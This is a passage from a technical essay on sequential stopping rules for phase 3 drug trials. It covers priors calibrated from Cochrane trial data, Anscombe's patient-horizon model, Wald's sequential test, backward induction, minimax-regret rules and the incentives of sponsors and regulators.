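| Similar drugs alone | 0 and 5.4 | 50% | 3.5 | 16% |
| Similar drugs, updated on phase 2 | 5.4 and 3.7 | 7% | 5.7 | 2.5% |

Stopping looks safe under the first prior and much less so under the second. If the trial instead ran to 190 patients per arm with the same observed difference, all three posterior means would lie between 5.7 and 6.5. A sequential rule therefore depends most on the prior in the trials that stop earliest, which are also the ones that save the most patients. (The third prior is only approximate. If the similar drugs had all passed phase 2 themselves, updating on phase 2 data partly counts that success twice.)

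Where data are scarce, a sponsor can ask experts. Sokolova and colleagues favour asking clinicians about quantities they can picture, such as the share of patients who would respond to a 10 mg dose, and deriving the prior for the model's coefficients from the answers. They also warn against priors that only look neutral. A prior that treats every response rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely in each arm implies a 72% chance that the drug changes the response rate by more than 15 percentage points. Drugs that reach phase 3 typically change such rates by a few points. A sponsor can catch this kind of mistake without running a trial, by calculating what the prior predicts about a familiar quantity and comparing it with experience.

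A sponsor usually gains from an optimistic prior, so the regulator has to agree to the prior. Adusumilli and Vemulapati assume that the two share one. They argue that sponsors must disclose what they know before phase 3, and that discussion will then lead both parties to agree, as Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem implies. But that theorem applies to people who start from the same prior and differ only in their information, so it doesn't cover a sponsor and a regulator who interpret the same phase 2 report differently. Estimating the prior from historical data seems more promising, because both sides can check the calculation. Adusumilli and Vemulapati think this works better for drugs in established classes than for the first drug of its kind.

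### Estimating a distribution of effects from past trials

The Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews collects the results of many thousands of medical trials. van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2021), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, used it to estimate how effects vary, although nobody knows the true effect in any single trial. Their data are 23,747 pairs, each consisting of an estimated effect b and its standard error s. If the true effect is μ, then

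z = b/s = μ/s + noise,

where the noise follows the standard normal distribution. The term μ/s is the signal-to-noise ratio, the true effect measured in standard errors. The distribution of z across trials is therefore the distribution of signal-to-noise ratios, blurred by noise of a known size. Removing the blur, a step called deconvolution, recovers the original distribution. For the variance this is simple subtraction: if the z-statistics had a variance of 10.7, the signal-to-noise ratios would have a variance of 9.7. To recover the whole shape, van Zwet and colleagues fitted a mixture of four normal distributions.

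Van Zwet and colleagues estimate that half of the trials have a signal-to-noise ratio below 0.84 in absolute value. A trial with a ratio of 0.84 has about a 13% chance of a significant result in either direction, far below the 80% or 90% that sponsors plan for. The standard deviation of the ratios is about 2.1, much larger than one would expect from the median, because a minority of trials have very large ratios.

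Priors of this kind can improve estimates considerably. *Meta-analysis with a single study* compares ordinary and Bayesian estimates in 18,368 simulated trials. The root mean squared error was 0.38 for the ordinary estimates and 0.29 for the Bayesian ones. Among significant results, the ordinary estimates overstated the size of the effect by an average of 0.21, while the Bayesian ones were almost exactly right on average.

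However, the past trials have to be a fair sample. If journals and sponsors leave disappointing results unpublished, the estimated distribution will be too wide. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) addresses this problem. Someone also has to decide which trials count as similar. van Zwet and Gelman compared 178 placebo-controlled phase 3 trials with 86 replications of psychology experiments. At z = 1.96, the chance that the true effect has the opposite sign is about 3% in the phase 3 trials and 9% in psychology. The best estimate of the true effect is the observed effect divided by 1.15 in the phase 3 trials and by 1.7 in psychology.

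### From the Cochrane database to a standard deviation of 3.12

Adusumilli and Vemulapati use a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 3.12 in trial-time units. One unit is the standard error of a trial with 300 participants, or 1.73 mmHg for the blood-pressure drug, so the standard deviation is the 5.4 mmHg used above. They credit the 3.12 to van Zwet and colleagues, but the published mixture has a standard deviation of about 2.1, or 3.6 mmHg. The 178 phase 3 trials that van Zwet and Gelman analysed give a much closer value of about 3.0. The calibration concerns phase 3 trials, so 3.12 is reasonable even though the cited source does not seem to support it.

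The units are a bigger problem. A signal-to-noise ratio depends on the size of the trial as well as on the drug, so treating the ratios as effects in trial-time units assumes that every trial had 300 participants. With 300 participants, a ratio of 1 from a trial of 75 would become 2, and a ratio of 1 from a trial of 1,200 would become 0.5. *Reinterpretation of the results of randomized clinical trials*, which also uses Cochrane data, notes that the number of participants varies widely. If every trial had 133 participants, a standard deviation of 2.1 would convert to about 3.1, and it would shrink if the trials had more than 300. A single multiplier cannot fully correct for differences in trial size, because researchers tend to run large trials when they expect small effects.

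The conversion also has to happen only once, before the trial starts. van Zwet and Gelman point out that a normal prior on the signal-to-noise ratio implies a narrower prior on the effect as the sample grows. If that prior had a standard deviation of 3.12 at every sample size, the posterior mean would be 91% of the observed difference after both 300 and 30,000 participants. Adusumilli and Vemulapati avoid this problem by fixing the prior at the 300-participant scale.

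A normal distribution fits the phase 3 trials fairly well. The median absolute value of their ratios is about 1.8, compared with 2.0 for a normal distribution with the same spread. It fits the whole database badly. The median absolute value there is 0.84, but a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3.12 would put it at 2.1, which leaves out most of the drugs that do almost nothing. *Using Prior Studies to Design Experiments* (2026) shows how to build a prior from earlier studies with or without the normal assumption.

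The mean of zero is the hardest part of the prior to accept. It implies that half of the drugs entering phase 3 are worse than the control, and that 27% of 300-participant trials would show the drug to be significantly worse. Few sponsors would pay for phase 3 with those odds. Adusumilli and Vemulapati defend the choice because it treats the two arms symmetrically, and add that the Cochrane estimates also have a mean close to zero. But van Zwet and Gelman's method assumes symmetry around zero, so that the conclusions are the same whether deaths or survivors are counted. A distribution estimated this way cannot show whether new treatments usually beat old ones.

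### The number of future patients

The value of a correct decision depends on how many people it will affect. Francis Anscombe proposed a simple way to account for this in 1963, in a review of a book by Armitage. *Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited* (Jobjörnsson and Christensen, 2017) describes his model, which has a fixed total of N patients, called the patient horizon, including those in the trial. The trial treats n pairs of patients, giving each treatment to one patient in each pair. Everyone else then receives whichever treatment looks better.

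In this model, the loss from sampling is the benefit that trial patients miss by getting the worse treatment, and money is not counted. If the treatments differ by |μ|, a trial with n pairs loses n|μ|, and choosing the wrong treatment afterwards loses another (N − 2n)|μ|. A larger trial increases the first loss and makes the second less likely.

Chernoff and Petkau (1979), in *Sequential Medical Trials Involving Paired Data*, give the best fixed size for a normal prior with mean zero. The reason it grows as √N is fairly intuitive:

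1. With n pairs, the standard error is proportional to 1/√n. The trial is likely to pick the wrong treatment only if the true difference is about that small or smaller.
2. The prior probability of such a small difference is also proportional to 1/√n.
3. When the choice is wrong, the loss per future patient is the difference itself, again about 1/√n.
4. Multiplying the probability by the loss gives an expected loss per future patient proportional to 1/n, so the total for N patients is proportional to N/n.

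Write σ for the standard deviation of the difference within a pair and σ₀ for the prior standard deviation. When N is large, the total expected loss is approximately the average size of μ multiplied by

n + Nσ²/(4σ₀²n).

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, at n = (σ/2σ₀)√N. The exact formula is

n = N / (3 + √(9 + 4Nσ₀²/σ²)).

For the blood-pressure drug, σ² is 450. With a prior standard deviation of 5.4 mmHg, the best fixed trials are:

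| Patient horizon | Pairs in the trial | Share of all patients in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 77 | 7.7% |
| 200,000 | 866 | 0.9% |
| 20,000,000 | 8,766 | 0.09% |

The conventional trial with 190 patients per arm is best for a horizon of about 10,500, which is very small for a blood-pressure drug. The horizon does not have to be exact. Overestimating it by a factor of four roughly doubles the size of the trial and raises the expected loss by about 25%.

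Chernoff and Petkau also compare how the loss grows with the horizon N. If doctors never choose a treatment and keep splitting patients evenly, the loss grows in proportion to N. It grows as √N with the best fixed trial and only as (log N)² with the best sequential rule. Jobjörnsson and Christensen cite later work by Stallard and colleagues that extends the √N result for fixed trials to many other kinds of outcome and measures of benefit.

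Anscombe's model requires N, which doctors rarely know because a better drug may arrive next year, and it ignores that patients outside the trial are treated before its result is known. Jobjörnsson and Christensen extend the model to a random horizon and to a standard treatment that other patients receive during the trial. They also report a common criticism that the model gives too little weight to ethics. It counts a benefit lost by a trial patient the same as one lost by a future patient, even though doctors have a particular duty to the patients they are treating. Chernoff and Petkau added ethical costs to the model in 1985.

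### Money, delay and the 2026 calibration

In commercial trials the sponsor pays for each participant. Adusumilli and Vemulapati assume that the cost is proportional to the number of observations. They leave out the fixed cost of setting up a trial because the sponsor has already spent that money when it decides whether to continue.

Their model has no separate cost of delay, although delay can matter as much as the direct expense. Suppose a trial enrols 25 patients a month and each month's delay costs the sponsor $1 million in lost sales. Delay then adds $40,000 per patient to the cost of continuing, roughly doubling the figure in their calibration. Delay also harms future patients if the drug works, and this harm does not appear in the sponsor's accounts. Both Anscombe's model and the 2026 model assume that outcomes arrive immediately. If outcomes take a year, a sponsor may have enrolled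 hundreds more patients before learning that it could have stopped.

Adusumilli and Vemulapati use these inputs:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a typical phase 3 trial | 300 | Median estimated by Chen and colleagues from two decades of registered trials |
| Cost per participant | $41,000 | Median reported by Moore and colleagues in 2018 |
| Total value of approval to the sponsor | $802 million | Estimate by Tetenov in 2016 |
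| Private benefit, whatever the drug's effect | $46.3 million | Assumption: $802 million divided by √300 |
| Prior mean | 0 | Assumption, with some support from Cochrane data |
| Prior standard deviation | 3.12 | Cochrane data, with the assumptions about size and shape discussed above |
| Cost-benefit ratio | 0.265 | 300 × $41,000, divided by $46.3 million |

At this ratio, a 300-participant trial costs $12.3 million, a little over a quarter of the private benefit, which is the profit the sponsor would make from approval even if the drug did nothing. The rest of the $802 million depends on how well the drug works. Nobody observes the split directly, so Adusumilli and Vemulapati infer it from a scaling argument. They assume that the relevant population is of the order of n^(3/2) and the relevant effects are of the order of 1/√n, where n is the size of a typical trial. For both kinds of profit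 to matter, the private benefit must then be smaller than the total by a factor of about √n.

This argument gives only an order of magnitude. It also implies that if the typical trial had 1,200 participants, the private benefit would halve to about $23 million, even though the drug and its market were the same. The resulting share of total profit, 5.8%, may well be plausible, as Adusumilli and Vemulapati say, but that is a judgement. The assumed population also looks low, because 300^(3/2), taken literally, is about 5,200 patients.

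They therefore try other values. Counting the whole $802 million as private benefit, which they consider almost certainly unrealistic, lowers the ratio to 0.0153. The average trial under their rule is then longer than the fixed one instead of much shorter. Halving or doubling the $46.3 million has little effect on when the trial stops.

The last input is the expected welfare the regulator requires. Adusumilli and Vemulapati set it to what a 300-participant trial would deliver under the same prior, 1.19 in trial-time units or about 2.1 mmHg per future patient. An error in the prior therefore affects both the stopping rule and the expected welfare that rule must deliver. With a prior standard deviation of 2.1 instead of 3.12, the required welfare would fall by more than a third.

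### The prior and utility in the usual formula

A sponsor who uses the standard sample-size formula makes none of these choices explicitly. Inoue and colleagues showed in 2005 that the formula can still be read as containing a prior and a utility. Sokolova and colleagues set out the calculation for a single average, where the effect is either zero or δ.

Suppose a Bayesian considers the two effects equally likely and both mistakes equally bad. The best rule is then to approve if the average exceeds δ/2, the midpoint. Whichever effect is real, the average has to miss by δ/2 to cause a mistake. With a standard error of σ/√n, the probability of a correct decision is

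Φ(δ√n / 2σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Substituting the frequentist sample size, n = (z_α + z_β)²(σ/δ)², cancels both δ and σ and leaves Φ((z_α + z_β)/2). For a one-sided 5% test with 90% power, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 1.282, so the probability is Φ(1.463), the 92.8% in the earlier example. That is why the frequentist and the Bayesian both needed 857 observations there, with σ = 1 and δ = 0.10. If δ is 0.05, both need about 3,426.

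The frequentist and the Bayesian agree on the sample size but not yet on the decision. With 857 observations, the frequentist approves the drug if the average exceeds 0.056, and the Bayesian if it exceeds 0.050. The frequentist approves a useless drug 5% of the time and rejects a good one 10% of the time, while both rates are 7.2% for the Bayesian. For the cutoffs to match, the Bayesian must consider approving a useless drug 1.7 times as bad as rejecting a good one. With the regulator's usual 2.5% false-approval rate and 90% power, the ratio is 3. Both ratios assume that the drug is as likely to work as not. If only one candidate drug in five works, the regulator's test implies a ratio of 0.75, so rejecting a good drug would be the worse mistake. The test fixes only the combination of prior odds and losses, and many different pairs produce the same cutoff.

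Inoue and colleagues extend the result to a normal prior, but only if its standard deviation is proportional to δ. The Bayesian would then have to widen the prior whenever the sponsor chose a larger δ, whatever the evidence from earlier trials. The 92.8% is also based only on conventional error rates. In Anscombe's model the right target depends on the number of future patients, and twenty million of them would justify aiming for a much better chance of choosing correctly.

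## Computing when to stop and when to approve

Given a prior, a value for the right decision and a cost per participant, one can calculate the best stopping rule. The calculation is simplest when one decision-maker bears all the costs and receives all the benefits. Suppose a national health service pays for a trial of the blood-pressure drug and will later treat the patients itself. After each batch of results, the service can approve the drug, reject it or pay for more data.

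### Two possible effects

The theory of sequential testing began with a US Navy captain's complaint during the Second World War. The Navy compared two designs of projectile by firing a fixed number of pairs of rounds, perhaps 1,000, and counting how often each design did better. The captain objected that an experienced officer would often see after a few hundred rounds that the rest were a waste. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis, then working in a government statistics group, could not solve the problem and took it to Abraham Wald, whose book *Sequential Analysis* appeared in 1947.

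Wald's simplest case, the sequential probability ratio test, allows only two possible effects, such as zero and 5 mmHg for the blood-pressure drug. After each pair of patients, the statistician recalculates the probability ratio given earlier for these two effects, exp[(5d − 12.5) × n/450]. The trial ends in approval if the ratio reaches an upper limit A, ends in rejection if it falls to a lower limit B, and otherwise continues.

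The limits follow from the error rates. Any set of results that ends in approval is at least A times as probable if the drug works as if it does not. The chance of approving a good drug is therefore at least A times the chance of approving a useless one. For 90% power and a 2.5% type I error rate, A is about 0.9/0.025, or 36. The same reasoning for rejections gives a B of about 0.1/0.975, or 0.103. (The limits are approximate because the last result usually carries the ratio slightly past them.)

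The health service approves the drug when the observed difference d reaches 2.5 + 322/n and rejects it when d falls to 2.5 − 205/n. With 100 patients per arm, it approves at 5.7 mmHg or more, rejects at 0.5 or less, and continues the trial in between. With 190 per arm, it continues only between 1.4 and 4.2.

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same two error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two effects is true. Here the test needs an average of about 216 patients if the drug works and 153 if it does not, compared with 380 in the fixed trial. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), which applies sequential tests to machine-learned policies, describes Wald and Wolfowitz's result as an extension of the standard theory of fixed-size tests.

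The proof does not cover effects between the two. If the true effect is 2.5 mmHg, the ratio does not drift in either direction, the average sample size rises to about 294 patients, and some trials run well past 380. Minimising the average sample size at an effect like this is a separate task, which *Optimal sequential procedures with Bayes decision rules* (2008) identifies as the modified Kiefer-Weiss problem.

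### From error rates to losses

In 1949 Kenneth Arrow, David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick solved the Bayesian version, in which the decision-maker chooses losses instead of error rates. Let L₀ be the loss from approving a useless drug, L₁ the loss from rejecting a good one, and c the cost of another observation. If p is the current posterior probability that the drug works, the smallest expected loss from now on, J(p), is

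J(p) = the smallest of (1 − p)L₀, pL₁, and c + the average of J(p′),

where p′ is the posterior probability after the next observation. The three terms are the expected losses from approving now, rejecting now and continuing.

The number of patients so far does not appear in this equation. If p is 60%, the prospects are the same after 20 patients as after 500, so the best decision is too. The solution is therefore a pair of constant thresholds. The health service approves when p rises to the upper one, rejects when it falls to the lower one, and otherwise continues the trial.

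This is Wald's test in another form, because the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the probability ratio, so a threshold for p is also a threshold for the ratio. If both effects are equally likely beforehand, a ratio of 36 corresponds to a posterior probability of 97.3%, and a ratio of 0.103 to 9.3%. Wald's user chooses the error rates and derives the thresholds from them, whereas a Bayesian chooses the losses and the cost, which determine the thresholds and therefore the error rates.

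### Backward induction

The equation for J(p) is circular, because the value of continuing depends on J itself. An observation is only worth buying because of what the decision-maker will do after seeing it, and that may include buying another. Backward induction removes the circularity by starting from the end. It works for any prior, so the steps below use the posterior mean m instead of p:

1. Set a deadline, say 3,000 participants, when the trial must end. At that point the health service approves if m is at least zero, so the decision is worth m if m is positive and zero otherwise.
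2. Go back one batch. For each possible m, average the deadline values over the results that the last batch could produce, then subtract the cost of the batch. This is the value of continuing.
3. Compare it with the value of deciding immediately, and record the larger of the two.
4. Go back another batch and repeat, using the recorded values in place of the deadline values. Continue to the start of the trial.
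5. At each stage, find the values of m where stopping and continuing are worth the same. These form the stopping boundary.
6. Move the deadline further out and repeat until the early part of the boundary no longer changes.

*Bayesian Quickest Change Point Detection with Sampling Right Constraints* (2013) uses this approach, solving the problem with a deadline and then moving the deadline ever later, for the related problem of detecting when a process has changed. With a normal prior, the calculation for a drug trial takes little computing. The posterior mean and the number of participants summarise everything relevant, so a two-dimensional grid is enough.

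### What the next 100 participants are worth

One step can be done by hand, using Adusumilli and Vemulapati's calibrated prior. This prior has mean zero and variance 3.12², or 9.7344, in trial-time units (1.73 mmHg each). In these units, σ is 1 and the observed difference at trial time t has variance 1/t.

Suppose 100 participants have completed the trial, so t = 1/3. The posterior variance is then 1/(1/9.7344 + 1/3), or 2.293. After another 100 it will be 1.300, whatever the results are. What nobody knows yet is where the posterior mean will be. Seen from now, it is normally distributed around its current value m, with a variance equal to the fall in the posterior variance:

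s² = 2.293 − 1.300 = 0.994, so s ≈ 0.997.

The next batch is useful only if it reverses the decision. If m is positive, that means pushing the posterior mean below zero, in which case the health service avoids approving a drug it now expects to be harmful. Averaging that gain over all possible results gives the value of the batch:

s × [φ(u) − u(1 − Φ(u))], with u = |m|/s,

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ(u) is the area to the left of u.

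To compare this with the cost, suppose one unit of effect is worth $46.3 million to the health service across all future patients. This is the calibration's figure for the sponsor's private benefit, and using it here keeps the cost of 300 participants at 0.265 units. The next 100 participants cost $4.1 million, or about 0.088 units.

| Posterior mean after 100 participants | Chance that the next 100 reverse the decision | Value of the next 100 | In dollars |
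|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.398 | $18.4 million |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.197 | $9.1 million |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | $3.8 million |
| 2 | 2% | 0.008 | $0.4 million |

The batch is worth more than four times its cost when the posterior mean is zero, but less than a tenth of its cost when the mean is 2. By this calculation, it is better to stop and approve the drug when the mean is 2.

A posterior mean of 2 after 100 participants corresponds to an observed difference of 2.62 units, or 4.5 mmHg, because the data have 76% of the weight and the prior has the rest. The standard error is 1.73 units, so z is 1.51. In a fixed trial of this size, the regulator would have required a z of 1.96 and rejected the drug. The health service approves it despite a 9% chance that it is worse than the control, because further testing would cost more than the information is worth.

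### Why looking one step ahead is not enough

This calculation assumes that the health service must decide after the next batch. As with investigators C and D, the cutoff for stopping depends on what it may do afterwards:

| Options after the first 100 participants | Stop if the posterior mean is at least |
|---|---|
| One more participant, then decide | 0.28 |
| 100 more, then decide | 0.97 |
| 100 more, then another 100 if needed | 1.06 |
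| Any number of further batches of 100 | 1.08 |
| Any number of participants, with continuous checking | about 1.8 |

The first row shows that a short horizon can badly mislead. At a posterior mean of 1, a single participant has practically no chance of reversing the decision, so each participant looks worthless alone, even though a longer run of them could easily reverse it.

The cutoff is much higher under continuous checking than with batches of 100 because the health service can stop as soon as a few more good results arrive. At a posterior mean of 1.5, it would enrol a few more people if it could stop at any time, but it would not commit to paying for 100. So a trial with only a few scheduled looks should stop more readily at each of them. Even the highest cutoff in the table is below 2, so stopping at z = 1.51 is also right in the full solution, given this prior and this cost.

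### Why the boundary shrinks under a normal prior

With two possible effects, the thresholds are constant. With a normal prior, they move towards zero as the trial goes on. For the same prior and cost, with continuous checking, the boundary is approximately:

| Participants so far | Stop if the posterior mean is at least this far from zero | In mmHg | Chance that the decision is wrong, when stopping here |
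|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.9 | 6.7 | 4% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 11% |
| 200 | 0.92 | 1.6 | 21% |
| 300 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 28% |
| 600 | 0.19 | 0.3 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 45% |

Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015) prove in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* that this boundary always falls and approaches zero. They study how long people take to choose between two items in laboratory experiments, but the mathematics is the same for a drug and a control.

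They explain the difference by considering a tie late in the trial. Suppose the two arms are level after 1,000 participants. A decision-maker who is certain that one arm is better by a fixed amount must attribute the tie to chance. The odds on which arm is better are even again, and there is as much reason to continue as there was at the start. A decision-maker with a normal prior infers that the drug and the control are nearly equivalent. Choosing the wrong one would then do little harm, so it makes sense to stop.

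The value of information falls for the same reason. When the decision is exactly tied, data from the next 100 participants are worth 0.398 after the first 100, 0.183 after 300 and 0.064 after 1,000. If those data cost 0.088, they are worth less than they cost after about 700 participants, even with a tied decision.

The last column of the boundary table shows that a trial that stops at 600 participants picks the wrong treatment 39% of the time. These are the trials in which the drug and the control are hardest to tell apart, and by then the wrong choice usually means a loss of about 1 mmHg or less for a patient. Early decisions are the most reliable, contrary to the usual worry about trials that stop early. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that this holds on average under a normal prior, provided the prior is right. By contrast, with a constant boundary on the running total of the evidence,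 accuracy does not depend on when the trial stops.

The boundary at any moment depends on the current posterior variance, whether the information came from the prior or from the trial. A prior with a smaller standard deviation therefore moves the trial further along the same boundary curve. The calibrated prior carries as much information as 31 participants showing no difference, and a prior with a standard deviation of 2.1 carries as much as 68. With the narrower prior, the boundary after 100 participants is the one that the calibrated prior would give after 137.

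There is no exact formula for the curve. Fudenberg and colleagues approximate it, in trial-time units, as v²/4c, where v is the posterior variance and c is the cost of 300 participants. In this example the approximation works only late in the trial, although they call it a good numerical fit. After 1,000 participants it gives 0.080, close to the true value of 0.074, but after 100 it gives 5.0 instead of 1.8. At a posterior mean of 5.0, the chance that the drug is harmful is about 1 in 2,000, and learning the true effect exactly would be worth less than the cost of one participant. A sponsor planning a real trial should therefore compute the curve by backward induction.

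The boundary's shape also depends on the assumption that every observation costs the same. Fudenberg and colleagues show that almost any boundary can be optimal with a suitable cost schedule. For example, the boundary could widen over time if the cost per observation fell quickly enough as more hospitals joined. A fixed end date makes the boundary narrow over time, even when the treatment effect can take only two values.

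### A stopping rule for those who will not name a prior

Some decision-makers have no prior they could defend. Adusumilli (2025), in *How to sample and when to stop sampling*, derives a rule for them based on regret. Regret is the difference between the welfare a decision-maker achieves and what someone who already knew the true effect would have achieved without a trial. It has two parts: the benefit lost by choosing the wrong treatment, and the cost of the trial. For a true effect μ, the expected regret is

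|μ| × (chance of choosing the wrong treatment) + c × (average length of the trial).

The minimax-regret rule minimizes the largest regret over all values of μ. Maximizing the lowest possible welfare instead would be useless here because, as Adusumilli points out, that criterion always recommends keeping the existing treatment without running a trial.

The resulting rule is very simple. The trial stops when the difference in average outcomes, multiplied by the number of observations, passes a constant, and the decision-maker then adopts whichever treatment did better. With σ again the sum of the two arms' standard deviations, the condition is

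t × |d| ≥ 0.536 × σ × (σ/2c)^(1/3).

With σ = 1 and c = 0.265, the constant is 0.663. For the blood-pressure drug, the trial stops when the number of participants times the difference in mmHg reaches about 344. A difference of 3.4 mmHg is enough after 100 participants, and 1.1 mmHg after 300. Because of the cube root, the rule is fairly insensitive to the cost per participant, which would have to be eight times as high to halve the threshold.

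To derive it, Adusumilli treats the problem as a game against an imaginary opponent who chooses the prior in order to maximise regret:

1. Suppose the opponent makes the drug either better or worse than the control by a fixed amount, with equal probability. This is the two-point problem again, so the decision-maker's best reply is a constant threshold.
2. Suppose the decision-maker uses a constant threshold. The expected regret then depends only on the size of the effect. If the effect is tiny, a mistake costs almost nothing. If it is very large, mistakes are rare. Regret is greatest somewhere in between, so the opponent chooses that size.
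3. There is a threshold and an effect size for which each is the best reply to the other. That threshold is the minimax-regret rule, and the opponent's choice is the least-favourable prior.

In the example, the least-favourable prior puts half its weight on an effect of 0.89 units and half on −0.89, or 1.5 mmHg in either direction. Under this prior, the rule picks the wrong treatment about 23% of the time. This rate is the same for every cost and variance because the least-favourable effect changes with them. If participants cost eight times as much, for example, the threshold halves and the least-favourable effect doubles, which leaves the rate unchanged.

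The 23% error rate, which would be very high for a confirmatory trial, applies to an effect of 1.5 mmHg, less than a third of what clinicians consider important. If the true effect is 5 mmHg, the rule picks the wrong treatment about 2% of the time, and the trial stops after an average of 66 participants. Trials are longest on average when the effect is zero, at about 132 participants.

The rule makes the same decisions as a Bayesian using the least-favourable prior, so it is less free of priors than it sounds. That prior depends on the cost of participants. If they become more expensive, the rule behaves as though the drug's effect were larger, which makes no sense as a belief about the drug. The rule is better understood as protection against the worst case. The decision-maker still has to say how much a unit of effect is worth, so the rule removes only one of the three difficult inputs.

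The proof covers only data that arrive continuously with normal noise. Adusumilli shows that the same rule is approximately optimal for other kinds of outcome when each observation costs little compared with the benefit of choosing correctly, as in most phase 3 trials. Simulation is needed to check how good the approximation is in a trial of 100 people.

### Dividing participants between the arms

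A sequential trial could also use its results to decide which treatment the next participant receives. Under minimax regret there is nothing to gain from this. The best plan is the Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, which assigns participants in proportion to how variable the outcomes are in each arm:

share receiving the new treatment = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₀),

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations with the new treatment and the control.

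The Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of the difference for a given number of participants. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 20 mmHg on the drug and 10 on the control, two thirds of participants should receive the drug. With 300 participants, the variance of the observed difference is then 400/200 + 100/100, or 3. An equal split gives 3.33 and would need 333 participants to reach 3. When both arms are equally variable, as in the blood-pressure trial, the Neyman allocation is an equal split.

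The allocation does not depend on the cost of sampling or on which treatment is ahead. Adusumilli finds that the same allocation is also best when the sample size is fixed, so researchers can keep their usual randomisation even if the trial may stop early. The stopping rule also requires this allocation, because with another split the chance of a mistake would depend on the average outcome in each arm as well as on the difference between them, and the worst-case regret would have no limit.

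Normal priors lead to almost the same answer. According to Adusumilli, Liang and colleagues showed in 2022 that the best allocation may vary at first but becomes the Neyman allocation after a set time. Adusumilli and Vemulapati extend the result to trials in which the sponsor and regulator have different goals, since both still want the posterior variance to fall as fast as possible for the money spent.

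In practice, nobody knows the two standard deviations in advance. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) analyses a rule that estimates them in a pilot and then sets the shares for the main trial. In the worst case, the expected loss from getting the shares wrong shrinks with the square root of the pilot's size, so making the pilot four times as large halves the loss. If outcomes vary appreciably in both arms, the same increase cuts the loss to a quarter.

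### The boundaries on one scale

All of these rules can be expressed as the z-statistic at which a trial stops and the drug wins approval. The table uses the blood-pressure drug and the inputs above:

| Participants | 1.96 rule, if this is the planned size | Sequential probability ratio test, 0 against 5 mmHg | Normal prior | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.96 | 4.38 | 2.49 | 2.10 |
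| 100 | 1.96 | 2.98 | 1.38 | 1.15 |
| 200 | 1.96 | 2.70 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 300 | 1.96 | 2.69 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 600 | 1.96 | 2.92 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 1.96 | 3.32 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

The normal-prior and minimax-regret rules take opposite approaches to priors, but their thresholds are close between about 100 and 300 participants. The difference in shape is easier to see when the thresholds are expressed in terms of the running total, t × d. The minimax threshold stays at 0.66, while the normal-prior threshold is between 0.7 and 0.8 for the first 200 participants, then falls to 0.40 at 600 and 0.26 at 1,000. The choice of rule therefore matters most in long trials where the arms are nearly level, although the decision itself is least important in those trials.

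The low thresholds in the last two columns come from the losses, not from early stopping itself. The sequential probability ratio test also checks the data continuously, yet it never approves a drug with z below about 2.68. In this example it keeps the type I error rate at 2.5%, whereas the other two sequential rules treat the drug and the control symmetrically and approve half of all drugs whose effect is exactly zero. Under the losses these two rules use, such an approval does no harm, because patients do equally well on either treatment.

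A health service may reasonably disagree if the new drug costs more or has side effects that blood pressure does not capture. It can first convert those drawbacks into mmHg and subtract them from the effect. If they are equivalent to 2 mmHg, the drug has to beat the control by that much to be as good overall, and a drug with no effect on blood pressure counts as harmful. Under the minimax-regret rule, the difference needed for approval after 100 participants rises from 3.4 mmHg to 5.4 mmHg, a z-statistic of 1.8. A company that profits from approval whatever the effect has a reason to lower the difference needed.

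## When the sponsor runs the trial and the regulator decides

A company gains from the approval of a drug that does not work, unlike the health service in the last set of examples. In Adusumilli and Vemulapati's model, the sponsor designs the trial and pays for it, while the regulator only decides whether to approve. The stopping rules computed so far do not suit this case, because the sponsor chooses when to stop but does not bear the full harm of a wrong approval.

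### Stopping as soon as the regulator would approve

If the regulator approves whenever the posterior mean is at least zero and the sponsor decides when to stop, the sponsor will stop as soon as the posterior mean reaches zero, because more data could only put the approval at risk. If the prior mean is already zero, the sponsor applies for approval without enrolling anyone.

The problem is clearer with a slightly pessimistic prior. Suppose the effects of blood-pressure drugs have a mean of −2 mmHg and a standard deviation of 5.4, so that 36% of the drugs are better than the control. If participants cost nothing, the sponsor keeps enrolling until the posterior mean reaches zero. This eventually happens for 71% of drugs, twice the share that are better than the control. At a posterior mean of zero, the effect is as likely to be negative as positive, so half of the approved drugs are worse than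 the control and their average effect is zero. Future patients therefore gain no more on average than if the regulator had rejected every drug without a trial. With a fixed trial of 300 participants and the same approval rule, the expected gain would be about 1.2 mmHg per future patient.

The sponsor reports all the data, and the regulator updates correctly. For any given data, the posterior does not depend on the stopping rule, but the sponsor's choice of rule determines which posteriors the regulator gets to see. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion, after a 2011 paper by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. In their model, the persuader can choose any experiment. The best experiment for the persuader leaves the decision-maker indifferent when approving and certain that the product is bad when rejecting. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) shows that a sponsor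 who can only choose when to stop does as well as one who can choose any experiment, once research costs and discounting become negligible.

### Pricing out useless drugs

One remedy is to make approval so unlikely for a bad drug that its sponsor never runs the trial. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, uses this idea to defend significance tests. The sponsor knows the drug's effect and the regulator does not. The argument runs as follows:

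1. The regulator commits to a test with type I error rate α before the sponsor decides whether to run a trial.
2. The trial costs c, and approval of a drug with no effect is worth b to its sponsor.
3. The sponsor of such a drug therefore expects to make αb − c, which is a loss if α is below c/b. Harmful drugs are even less likely to pass, so their sponsors stay out too.
4. A level stricter than c/b would deter some sponsors of good drugs without keeping out any more bad ones. The regulator should therefore set α equal to c/b.

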